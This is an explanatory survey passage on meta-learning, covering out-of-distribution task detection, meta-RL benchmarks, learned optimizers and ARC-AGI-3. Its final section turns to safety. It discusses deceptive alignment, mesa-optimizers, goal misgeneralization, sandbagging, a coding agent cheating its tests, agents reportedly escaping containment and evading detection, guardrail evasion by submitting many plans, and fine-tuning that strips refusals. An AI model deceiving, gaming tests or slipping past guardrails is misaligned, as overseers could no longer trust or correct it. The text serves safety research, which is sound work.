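A model that can't do an unfamiliar task can still be useful if it detects this and lowers its confidence, but its ordinary confidence may not fall by itself. In *Secure Out-of-Distribution Task Generalization with Energy-Based Models*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the uncertainty of a conditional neural process, the type of network that summarises its support set, could separate familiar sine waves from unfamiliar ones. The AUROC, this time for ranking unfamiliar tasks above familiar ones, was only 0.23, so the network was usually more certain about the unfamiliar waves.

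Energy-based meta-learning (EBML) trains networks to assign low "energy" to data like the training tasks and high energy to other data. For each new task, it sums two energies. One measures how poorly the support examples fit the model's summary of the task, and the other measures how unusual that summary is. A high total marks the task as unfamiliar. EBML uses only the support examples, so it can flag a task before the model answers any queries.

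Chen, Huang and colleagues added EBML to two existing few-shot classifiers. They trained on seven image datasets and tried to detect tasks from five others, with one example per class. The table compares EBML with using the classifier's highest predicted probability and with the best alternative they tested.

| Detection score (AUROC) | Simple CNAPs | TSA |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's highest probability | 0.86 | 0.89 |
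| Best alternative | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| EBML | 0.97 | 0.99 |

EBML also moves the model's summary of each task it flags back towards those of familiar tasks, to improve performance. This raised TSA's average accuracy on the five unfamiliar datasets from 59.2% to 60.2%.

When EBML was tested on predicting how strongly drug molecules bind to a target, it was much better at detecting unfamiliar molecules than at adapting to them. It recognised molecules of unfamiliar sizes almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99, but its predictions explained only about 7% of the variation in their binding strength, compared with 53% for familiar sizes. In this case, the best response to a task flagged as unfamiliar is to lower confidence or abstain.

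Even a good detector can raise many false alarms if unfamiliar tasks are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of them but also 4% of the familiar ones. It will flag about 48 unfamiliar tasks and 38 familiar ones. If the model abstains on every flagged task, almost half of its abstentions will be unnecessary.

A detection score also doesn't show how far confidence should fall. A detector might flag both birds and X-rays as unfamiliar, even though the model is right 75% of the time on the birds and 30% on the X-rays. A developer can fit a correction on a separate set of unfamiliar tasks, such as dividing the model's raw scores by a larger number when the energy is higher, which makes its probabilities less extreme. The developer then has to check the correction on other unfamiliar datasets, because one that works for birds may leave the model overconfident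 on X-rays.

### A test procedure

These studies suggest how to test a new meta-learning method for classification.

1. **Run strong baselines.** Train an ordinary classifier on the same data, with the same architecture, augmentation and tuning budget. Test it with a logistic regression on frozen features and with full fine-tuning. Include a network trained from scratch on each support set, and one with random frozen weights and a trained final layer.
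2. **Separate training from adaptation.** Let the ordinary classifier adapt with the meta-learner's own method, as Triantafillou and colleagues did. Give the meta-learner both its usual number of steps and the number the baseline gets. Choose the number of steps on validation tasks, not on the test tasks.
3. **Increase the unfamiliarity in stages.** Test new photographs of the training classes, new classes, a similar dataset and a very different one. Add a new kind of task if users might bring one. Use well over 20 new classes, and repeat the comparison on different random sets of them.
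4. **Measure calibration at every stage.** Most of the comparisons above rank methods by accuracy alone, so they leave open whether meta-learning or fine-tuning gives more reliable confidence on unfamiliar tasks. Report the log loss or Brier score, the calibration error and the accuracy for each dataset and support set size. An average over all datasets could hide overconfidence on X-rays behind underconfidence on birds.
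5. **Test detection and confidence together.** Report how often the detector misses unfamiliar tasks and flags familiar ones. Then measure calibration before and after the model lowers its confidence, on datasets that played no part in fitting the correction. Also report how many questions the model still answers, because a model that abstains on every difficult task can look very reliable.

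## Testing transfer in reinforcement learning and learned training rules

A few-shot image classifier is given its support set, but a reinforcement learning agent has to collect its own data by acting. In an unfamiliar environment, the agent can fail because it draws the wrong conclusion from its experience or because it never tries an action that would have given it useful information.

### Meta-World

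Early tests of meta-reinforcement learning used closely related tasks. MAML's cheetah had only two, running forwards and backwards. In *Meta-World*, Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) argued that training on such variations can't prepare an agent for entirely new tasks. They built 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm at a table, such as opening a door, pressing a button and inserting a peg, and defined three tests of increasing difficulty.

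- *ML1* uses a single task, such as pushing an object to a goal. The agent trains on 50 arrangements of object and goal and is tested on 50 others. It can't see the goal, so it has to find it by trial and error.
- *ML10* has ten families of tasks for training and five held-out families for testing.
- *ML45* has 45 training families and five held-out ones.

Object positions also vary within each family. If they were fixed, an agent could learn to tell doors from drawers by location alone.

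The table gives average success rates from an updated version of the paper. PEARL summarises recent experience and feeds the summary to the policy.

| Method | ML10, training families | ML10, held-out families | ML45, training families | ML45, held-out families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 44.4% | 31.6% | 40.7% | 39.9% |
| RL² | 86.9% | 35.8% | 70.0% | 33.3% |
| PEARL | 23.2% | 13.0% | 14.5% | 22.0% |

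RL² learned the ten training families well but scored 51 points lower on the held-out ones. These figures overstate the performance of all three methods because they average each run's highest success rate.

The held-out families are also fairly close to the training families, because Yu and colleagues chose the training tasks to share structure with the test tasks. *Hierarchical Transformers are Efficient Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2024) gives the example of opening a drawer after learning to close one. LaMer's held-out household chores were similarly close to its training chores.

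With only five test families, each accounts for 20 points of the average. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025) ranked seven methods on individual ML10 test tasks. The paper's method had the best average rank at closing a door, RL² at opening a drawer, and a transformer-based method called ECET at pulling a lever. A different set of five families could therefore have produced a different winner.

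*Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2022) tested its agent on the 45 training families instead of the held-out ones because the full benchmark was difficult. *Meta-World+* (2025), a standardised version of the benchmark, keeps the held-out families and scores methods by their mean success rate.

The held-out scores have since risen. In *METTA*, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) report success rates above 50% on the held-out families of both ML10 and ML45, up to about 40 points higher than the other methods they ran. METTA's memory is a small network that is trained with gradient steps on the agent's latest experience as it acts. At the end of each episode, METTA stores a summary that the policy can consult in later episodes.

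However, the agent can see the goal's position in ML10 and ML45, so it mainly has to recognise the task family. When Najar and colleagues turned off the gradient updates to the memory during testing, the ML10 score hardly changed. The high score is therefore better evidence that METTA learned widely useful arm movements than that it learns quickly from new experience. The size of its lead is also uncertain, because the other methods used their default settings and the same amount of training experience, which may have been too little for some of them.

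The updates did help when the agent had to discover something about its task. On ML1's pushing task, where the goal is hidden, METTA did much better in its first episode with the updates than without them, and the version without them was still behind after 25 episodes. METTA also did much worse without the updates in a maze that gives a reward only at the goal. In that maze, METTA visited 45% of the open area, compared with 25% for ECET and 33% for another transformer-based agent, and needed about half as many steps per episode. The test mazes differed from the training mazes only in where the agent and goal started.

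### Ordinary training followed by fine-tuning

Simple baselines often matched meta-learners in image classification. In *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022) tested whether the same was true for agents. Their baseline trains one policy on all the training tasks, then fine-tunes it on each new task with ordinary reinforcement learning. They compared it with Reptile, PEARL and RL², though not every method suited every benchmark.

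In Coinrun, a game about dodging obstacles to reach a coin, agents trained on up to 10,000 levels and then had 2 million steps on each of 20 new ones. The fine-tuned baseline learned fastest and finished highest. Reptile improved less, and RL² didn't improve with its weights fixed.

The robot-arm tests used 11 tasks from the RLBench collection. In each split, the agent trained on ten tasks and was tested on the eleventh, with a reward only for success. Even with no demonstrations of the new task, fine-tuning did as well as Reptile and much better than PEARL or training from scratch. Across all three benchmarks, which also included switching between Atari games, Mandi and colleagues found that fine-tuning equalled or beat meta-reinforcement learning, was simpler, and took less compute to train.

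PEARL's failure resembles the memorisation that Yin and colleagues found in image tasks. The RLBench tasks look so different that an agent can identify the task from one image. Training therefore did little to teach PEARL to identify a task from experience, and its summaries of experience were useless on the new task.

The comparison is good evidence about how well an agent eventually performs after further training, but weak evidence about how much it can learn in a few attempts. Mandi and colleagues required every task to be recognisable from a single observation, so an agent has little need to explore to identify the task. The inner loop is also long, at two million steps.

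### AdA and a very large set of worlds

Another possibility is that these agents saw too few kinds of task. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team tested this in the 2023 paper *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. Their agent, AdA, trained in XLand 2.0, a simulated three-dimensional world that can generate more than 10⁴⁰ tasks by varying the terrain, objects, goal and rules.

The rules specify what happens when certain objects meet. For example, a task might require a purple cube when the room has none, and the only way to make one might be to push a yellow ball against a black pyramid. When some or all of the rules are hidden, the agent has to try combinations, notice what each one produces and use that in the next attempt.

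AdA's training resembles RL² on a much larger scale, with a transformer as the memory. Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or impossible, so the team used an automatic curriculum. One version kept only new tasks of suitable difficulty, and another replayed tasks on which the agent seemed to have the most room to improve. Both worked better than picking tasks at random. A larger network, a longer memory and a larger pool of tasks also improved adaptation.

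The team compared AdA with people on 30 hand-designed tasks that AdA had not trained on. AdA improved about as fast as the human players, over a few attempts and within minutes of play. It often seemed to explore systematically, testing one combination, discarding it and trying the next.

AdA's held-out tasks combined terrain, goals and rules in new ways, but the simulator, the controls and the kinds of object and rule were the same as in training. By the standards of the regression experiments with small transformers, these tasks fall within the training distribution, though that distribution is very broad. The results show that the ability to discover hidden rules by experimenting can carry over to new rules of the same general form. AdA couldn't have played an Atari game, because nothing in its training connected Atari's images and controls to what it had learned.

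### Learning the update rule

An outer loop can train something that doesn't depend on what a game looks like, so that it carries over to a completely different game. Most reinforcement learning algorithms use update rules that people wrote, such as raising the probability of actions that earned more than expected. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind used an outer loop to find an update rule instead, and called the result DiscoRL.

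1. Many agents play different games. Each agent's network outputs the probability of each action and some extra predictions whose meaning nobody has fixed in advance.
2. A second network, the *meta-network*, reads a stretch of an agent's outputs and rewards. It then gives the agent new targets for its action probabilities and predictions.
3. The agent takes gradient steps towards those targets.
4. The outer loop works backwards through several of these updates and adjusts the meta-network so that the agents would have earned more reward afterwards.

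Step 4 uses the same kind of calculation as MAML, but instead of the starting weights, it improves the rule that changes the weights. New agents start without any skill at their game, so they can benefit from what DiscoRL has learned only through the rule.

Oh and colleagues discovered one version of their training rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games. On those games it beat every published rule, with a typical score nearly 14 times the human reference level. They then used Disco57 to train new agents on games they had not used to discover it.

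- On ProcGen, a collection of 16 games that includes Coinrun, it outperformed the published methods, including MuZero, one of DeepMind's strongest hand-designed algorithms.
- In NetHack, a very complex dungeon game, its result would have placed third among more than 40 entries in a 2021 contest, without the extra rewards and subtasks that people often add for this game.
- In Crafter, a survival game, its results were competitive with those of other methods.

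A second version, learned from 103 environments, did better on games outside its training. It reached human-level scores in Crafter and came close to MuZero in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. A version learned from simple grid worlds did much worse on Atari. As with in-context learners, transfer depended heavily on the variety and complexity of the training tasks.

The rule can transfer between games because the meta-network takes predictions, action probabilities and rewards as input, which every game has, rather than the screen image. But people chose those inputs, so the outer loop could not have discovered a rule that needs other information. The rule also needs a reward that measures the right thing, and finding one for a messy real task is often the harder problem. Each new agent still needs many millions of frames of play, so although DiscoRL makes learning more efficient, it remains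 much slower than AdA's.

### Learned optimizers

An optimizer turns a gradient into a change in the weights. Adam, the usual hand-designed optimizer, scales each weight's step according to its recent gradients. A learned optimizer replaces that formula with a small network, trained across many training runs to lower the loss quickly.

The most ambitious attempt was VeLO, which Metz and colleagues at Google released in 2022. Its outer loop used about 4,000 months of computing time on specialised chips. VeLO needs no step-size tuning. On about half of the 83 tasks in the team's own benchmark, it trained networks more than four times as fast as Adam with a tuned step size. But it did poorly on models with more than about 500 million weights, on training runs longer than about 200,000 steps, and in reinforcement learning.

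Rezk and colleagues (2023) got less favourable results when they independently tested VeLO on a standard industry benchmark in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*. They found that one of its settings did need tuning for each problem, and that it did not reduce training loss faster than its competitors.

Later versions take less computation to train. Moudgil and colleagues trained Celo (2025) in 24 GPU hours and reported that it beat tuned hand-designed optimizers on a varied set of unfamiliar tasks. In *μLO*, Thérien and colleagues rescaled the optimizer's inputs and steps according to the network's width. Their optimizers worked much better on networks wider than those they were trained on, and also on networks five times as deep and runs 25 times as long.

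The limits on size and length follow from how the outer loop works. Training a rule for runs of a million updates would require the outer loop to carry out many such runs, so designers train on short runs of small networks and hope the rule extends to longer runs and larger networks. A step that looks good over 1,000 updates can be too greedy over a million. For large language models, where a failed run can waste millions of dollars, a small average gain in speed may not justify the risk of failure.

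### Measuring skill acquisition with ARC-AGI-3

None of these tests puts a robot arm, an Atari player and a language model on one scale. François Chollet proposed a general measure in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, relative to what the system already knew, how much experience it had and how far the task required it to generalise. A simplified form is

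$$\text{intelligence} \sim \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

A program that masters a game after a billion practice matches is highly skilled, but it gets a low score because its skill is divided by the amount of practice. Nobody can measure prior knowledge or difficulty exactly for a real model, so a benchmark has to control them in other ways.

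The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, does this with a set of small puzzle games described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at least six levels. The player receives no instructions and isn't told the goal. To limit how much prior knowledge helps, the games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols and rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The designers also check whether games are too alike. Two games probably are if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

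The score counts only actions. According to the formula in *Schema* (2026), an agent that completes the first $k$ of a game's $L$ levels earns

$$\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l \cdot \min\big(1.15,\ (h_l/a_l)^2\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l}$$

Here $a_l$ is the agent's number of actions on level $l$, and $h_l$ is a baseline from people playing the game for the first time. The result can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Later levels count for more, and squaring increases the penalty for taking more actions than the baseline. An agent that completes all six levels with twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%, while one that matches the baseline but completes only the first four levels scores 48%.

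Although every action counts, the formula penalizes early exploration only lightly, because the first of six levels has a weight of 1 in 21. An agent can take three times as many actions as a person on that level and still score 100% if it takes about 2% fewer than a person on each later level. This weighting suits games whose later levels recombine what the player learned earlier. The summed reward on Norman and Clune's dark grid gave an untrained agent no similar chance to explore early at little loss of reward.

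Reasoning steps and tool calls don't count as actions. The score also ignores how much a model trained beforehand, whereas Chollet's definition divides by prior knowledge and experience. The benchmark therefore has to rely on hidden games to limit the advantage of prior training. The Foundation keeps 110 games private and publishes 25.

The two earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and 2, show why. Developers can generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the solutions until a test puzzle needs little new learning. The Foundation believes this happened, by accident or design. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, correctly named the colours behind the numbers in one puzzle, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colour code.

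### Who does well on ARC-AGI-3, and how

Leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, but they have since nearly solved it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote down a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning moves. Reasoning more before each move saved money by reducing the number of moves. In the standard set-up, the highest reasoning setting scored 62.7% for about $26,000, while the medium setting scored 38.6% for about $48,000.

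The software around a model has a large effect on its results. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With a "provider adapter", it also keeps its reasoning from one request to the next. The table shows ARC Prize's best results for GPT-6 Astra and the later results that *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December.

| Model | Standard set-up | With provider adapter |
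|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

OpenAI had already found this with an older model, GPT-5.6. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score tripled when OpenAI kept its earlier reasoning and compressed long histories. RL² likewise depends on carrying its hidden state from one attempt to the next. A low score in the standard set-up may therefore reflect lost memory more than a weak ability to learn.

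Entries in the ARC Prize contest, which must run offline on limited hardware, are easier to examine than the companies' models. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. ARC Prize described Tufa Labs' entry at the June milestone as a small open language model that played by writing and running Python code.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another highly ranked system, which scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules with short runs of actions, then record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. The agents learn during a game only through these files and the model's context. Frieder did not train weights on the test games or train a separate exploration policy, although one of the selected ARC-AGI-3 submissions switched after six hours to weights trained with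 reinforcement learning.

These systems combine a general language model with a place to keep notes and instructions to experiment. Their public descriptions give no sign that a reward for adaptation speed produced their scores. The companies behind the leading models don't publish full training recipes, so those models may have been trained with explicit meta-reinforcement learning. Even without it, pretraining on varied text and reinforcement learning on many kinds of problems would have given them practice at learning from context.

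### What carried over

The systems differ in what the outer loop produced and in how much experience they need on a new task.

| System | What carried over | What was new | Experience on each new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| METTA on ML10 and ML45 | Mostly a policy | Families of robot-arm tasks | Up to 25 episodes |
| Fine-tuned baseline in Coinrun | A policy, as a starting point | Game levels | 2 million steps |
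| AdA | A way of exploring | Rules and goals in a familiar simulator | A few attempts |
| DiscoRL | An update rule | Whole games, including pictures and controls | Many millions of frames |
| GPT-6 Astra | Reasoning and experimenting in context | Puzzle games with unstated rules | Often fewer actions than a person |

A policy is useful immediately, but only where the same movements still work. An update rule makes few assumptions about the task, so it applies almost anywhere but gives a new agent no prior knowledge of the task. Until recently, exploration strategies seemed to fall between the two, because AdA could explore efficiently only inside its own simulator. Language models now explore unfamiliar games efficiently without having trained in one simulator, probably because they can describe a new game in familiar terms, such as walls, keys and switches.

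To find out what transfers in a new system, a developer can score it on each held-out task family on the first attempt, after several attempts with the weights fixed, and after further training. A high first score suggests that a policy transferred, while a steep rise with fixed weights suggests good exploration or fast inference about the task. To test a learned update rule, the developer should use it to train new agents from random weights and compare their whole learning curves with those of agents trained by a well-tuned standard algorithm.

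## Safety effects of training models to learn fast

Tests before release show how a model behaves on the tasks its developers chose. Training a model to adapt quickly could make these tests less informative, because a model that keeps learning after release may stop behaving as it did in them. People also still have to decide which of a released model's outputs to check, and training for calibration could help them do this.

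### Using confidence to decide what to check

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions from hospital staff, and a pharmacist has time to check some of them. The model states 95% confidence in 600 answers, 80% in 250 and 50% in 150. If it is calibrated, these groups contain about 30, 50 and 75 wrong answers. The pharmacist catches 125 of the 155 errors by checking the 400 answers below 95%, and 5% of the unchecked answers are wrong. Checking 400 answers at random would catch only 62 errors on average.

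*GLiDE* (2026) calls the share of answers that skip the check *coverage* and the error rate among those answers *selective risk*. Here, coverage is 60% and selective risk is 5%.

Calibration alone isn't enough, because a calibrated model could give every answer the same confidence, and a pharmacist reviewing its answers would then have to choose at random which ones to check. A model that had learned to exploit the reward for its confidence ratings would send the pharmacist questions it could have answered.

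Now suppose the hospital opens a new department, and 180 of the 600 most confident answers are wrong instead of 30. If the other answers are as reliable as before, the pharmacist's checks won't reveal the change. Checking a random 50 of the 600 confident answers would reveal it, because that check should find about 15 errors instead of the two or three expected from a calibrated model.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found this problem in models that interpret satellite images. On clean data, the models' confidence was related to whether they were right. As conditions moved further from those in training, the benefit of setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions fell to zero, and for the most overconfident models, setting them aside made results worse.

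A change of group can affect reliability as much as a change of conditions. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) found that a text classifier with a single threshold for every language exceeded its reliability target in well-resourced languages and missed it in harder ones. Separate thresholds met the target in every language, but they required some labelled examples in each and sent much more text to people in some languages than in others.

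Disagreement between models can be a better warning than one model's confidence. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Beyond Bayes-optimality* that a standard meta-trained agent acts in new situations as if it knew the probabilities involved. They trained several agents on the same tasks from different starting weights. Such agents agree on familiar tasks and tend to disagree on unfamiliar ones. Another agent receives their estimates of each action's value and is trained on a sample of unfamiliar situations to learn how to act when the estimates disagree. It becomes cautious only if taking risks led to poor results in that sample. The experiments used simple decision problems, and agents with the same weakness could still agree on a wrong answer.

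Overseers also need to know what a model's confidence refers to. A coding agent can be 99% sure that its program will pass the tests because it has found a way to cheat them. To catch this, overseers would need a separate probability that the action is harmful or that a reviewer would object to it.

### Learned optimizers with their own goals

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) argues that training can produce a network that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches for outputs that score well on an objective represented inside the network. The paper calls such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, and its objective may differ from the one used in training. For example, an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors, and sees only red doors in training, might learn to seek either doors or red things. Its training score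 would be the same, but in a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to seek red things would navigate skilfully to those objects instead of the doors.

Hubinger and colleagues name RL² and the similar work by Wang and colleagues as the research closest to producing mesa-optimizers. In meta-learning, the designer explicitly sets out to create an inner learner. In MAML, the designer also writes the loss that the inner loop reduces. In RL², the outer loop rewards actions, and the network develops its own procedure for choosing them. That procedure could optimize for reward, or for something that always accompanied reward in the training tasks.

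The most serious version of the concern is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model performs well during training only to protect a different goal. Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for it. The model must have a goal that extends beyond the next weight update, understand what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end.

Fast learners may be more likely to meet some of these conditions. Memory that lasts across episodes could let a model work out the training objective before weight updates have corrected its goal. The model could also infer that training is over if its memory goes back further than it did in training. However, RL² keeps its weights fixed throughout a task, so its reward encourages planning across attempts but not across weight updates. Hubinger and colleagues describe their own analysis as speculative.

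Later experiments support parts of the argument. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) proposes that next-token training can produce a gradient-based optimizer inside a transformer, and that this optimizer fits a small model to the sequence read so far. That would be fairly harmless, since the inner optimizer's objective is also to predict well.

In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) tested how the reward shapes an in-context learner's decisions. Their agent had to identify a hidden target and could, at a penalty, use tools that gave uncertain evidence about it. When they rewarded only the final result, a small transformer behaved most like the optimal planner. When they rewarded the immediate progress from each step, it behaved most like a rule that looks one step ahead. The two versions tracked the evidence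 about equally well but used it differently to make decisions.

Wu and colleagues also found the difference in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, when they described the tools in words. Their method identifies which of several known strategies best matches a model's behaviour. Such a match is weaker evidence than finding a goal inside the network.

The evidence that agents can learn the wrong goal is clearer, though it comes mostly from ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents were trained on Coinrun levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end, still dodging obstacles competently. More varied training helps. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected them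 anywhere in the level.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why training can fail to correct an agent that pursues the wrong goal. Suppose the reward runs from 0 to 1, and only 1% of training mazes distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly then loses at most 0.01 of average reward, so training that stops slightly short of the optimum may never correct it. In two of the paper's three maze games, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal unless at least about 10% of the mazes distinguished the two goals.

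Their remedy is to train on the mazes where the agent has the highest regret:

$$\min_\pi \max_{\Lambda} \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \Lambda}\big[V^*(m) - V^\pi(m)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\Lambda$ is a distribution over mazes $m$, $V^\pi(m)$ is the agent's expected reward and $V^*(m)$ is the best possible. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret in the mazes that distinguish the two goals, so training concentrates on those mazes, however rare they are. The strongest version of the method pursued the right goal in every game, even when only one maze in 100,000 distinguished the goals. But it used exact regret, which is rarely available. With estimated regret, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare cases that distinguish the goals.

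Meta-learning can also change what a model optimizes for when the reward stays the same. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built a game in which defecting earns half a point more in the current round but loses a full point in the next. They wanted the learner to maximize only its current reward, which means defecting, and with ordinary training it did. When they added an outer loop that trained many learners at once and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best, many learners cooperated, giving up reward in the current round to get more in the next.

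Cooperation is harmless in this game, but the same incentive could lead a news recommender to make its users easier to predict. In a simulation, the outer loop made a recommender improve its accuracy faster, and users' interests also changed faster and further. Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier actions, largely solved the problem in the game but didn't work well for the recommender.

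Researchers still can't reliably predict from an agent's training history which goal it will pursue in a new setting. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this by training agents on one goal, or on two in succession, and then testing which goal they pursue in new settings.

### Fast learning from harmful data

A model that needs only five examples to learn a useful task may need only five to learn a harmful one, because the inner loop reduces whatever loss it is given. The experiments in earlier sections didn't measure whether meta-training makes harmful tasks easier to learn, but a few steps of fine-tuning can already remove the refusals that a language model learned in ordinary safety training. Anyone can do this fine-tuning if the model's weights are public.

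Fast learning also makes it harder to test what a model can do. A model trained with LaMer solved fewer MineSweeper boards on the first attempt than one trained the ordinary way, but many more within three attempts. A safety test that allowed only one attempt would have wrongly rated the LaMer model as less capable. A model rewarded for improvement might even have learned to do badly at first. Evaluators therefore need to test a model after it has had time to learn, including from harmful material.

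Meta-learning can also work in reverse, by finding starting weights from which harmful fine-tuning makes little progress. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call their version TAR. The inner loop simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, and the outer loop solves

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\mathrm{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

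Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the model after the simulated attack. $L_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is low when that model is still safe, and $L_{\text{retain}}$ is low when the original model keeps its ordinary abilities. The two $\lambda$ values set how much weight each loss gets. TAR uses the first-order MAML shortcut.

Tamirisa and colleagues chose an $L_{\mathrm{TR}}$ that rewarded the attacked model for being as uncertain as possible about dangerous material, which eventually blocked progress throughout the simulated attack. The more obvious choice, the negative of the attacker's own loss, made the attacker's loss rise sharply in the first few steps and then quickly fall again.

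The tests of TAR used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Guessing scores 25%, so a good safeguard keeps the model's score near that level. The results after fine-tuning are averages over up to 26 attacks.

| Subject | No safeguard | Best earlier safeguard, after attack | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
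| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

The protection lowered accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. TAR did less to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

Like other meta-learned skills, the resistance depended on the training distribution. Tamirisa and colleagues found it weaker against some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from the simulated attacks. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) later found that simple attacks worked against both TAR and one other defence. A developer shouldn't count on such training to make it safe to publish the weights of a model with dangerous knowledge.

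### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the 1990 paper on learned learning rules, wants to avoid rewarding the most capable systems for acting at all. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), written with colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions with calibrated probabilities. It would have no goals of its own to pursue in the world. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another system's proposed action would cause harm, and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

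Bengio launched a non-profit organisation, LawZero, in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In July 2026, Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* reported on LawZero's formal safety case, a structured argument that such a system would be safe. That September, Canada and Germany committed up to $300 million, according to PR Newswire's Chinese-language press release *LawZero 获加拿大与德国最高 3 亿美元联合资助承诺*. Be Giant described the system as still being built in November 2026, so the case for it is mainly theoretical.

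Interest has grown partly because of recent incidents. In a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to avoid detection.

A common objection is that a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A short program can list possible actions, use the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve some goal, carry out the most promising one and repeat. Better calibration would make that agent more effective. In Ortega and colleagues' method, a network trained only to predict an expert's actions similarly becomes an agent once software carries out its predictions.

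The proposal partly allows for this, because a guardrail is useful only if other people build agents. The predictor's developers could also control who can use it and which questions it answers, but neither measure would stop someone with a copy of the weights.

Models trained to predict may also have goals. Krueger and colleagues ran another test in which a deliberately wrong prediction made a later outcome easier to predict. Ordinary training produced honest predictions, but with the outer loop, learners often sacrificed accuracy on the current prediction to make later ones more accurate. A designer can reduce this risk by scoring a model only on outcomes its predictions can't affect, such as past events it hasn't seen.

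An agent may also select plans that are likely to get past a guardrail. If the guardrail misses 1% of harmful plans and the misses are independent, an agent that submits 100 different harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Overseers could lower that chance by stopping the agent at its first blocked plan.

Ordinary test cases may not reveal such misses. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a model trained to predict whether code is correct, and notes that different learned goals can fit the training code equally well but give different answers on code written to deceive. Developers would therefore need to measure a guardrail's calibration on plans that other systems have optimised to look safe.
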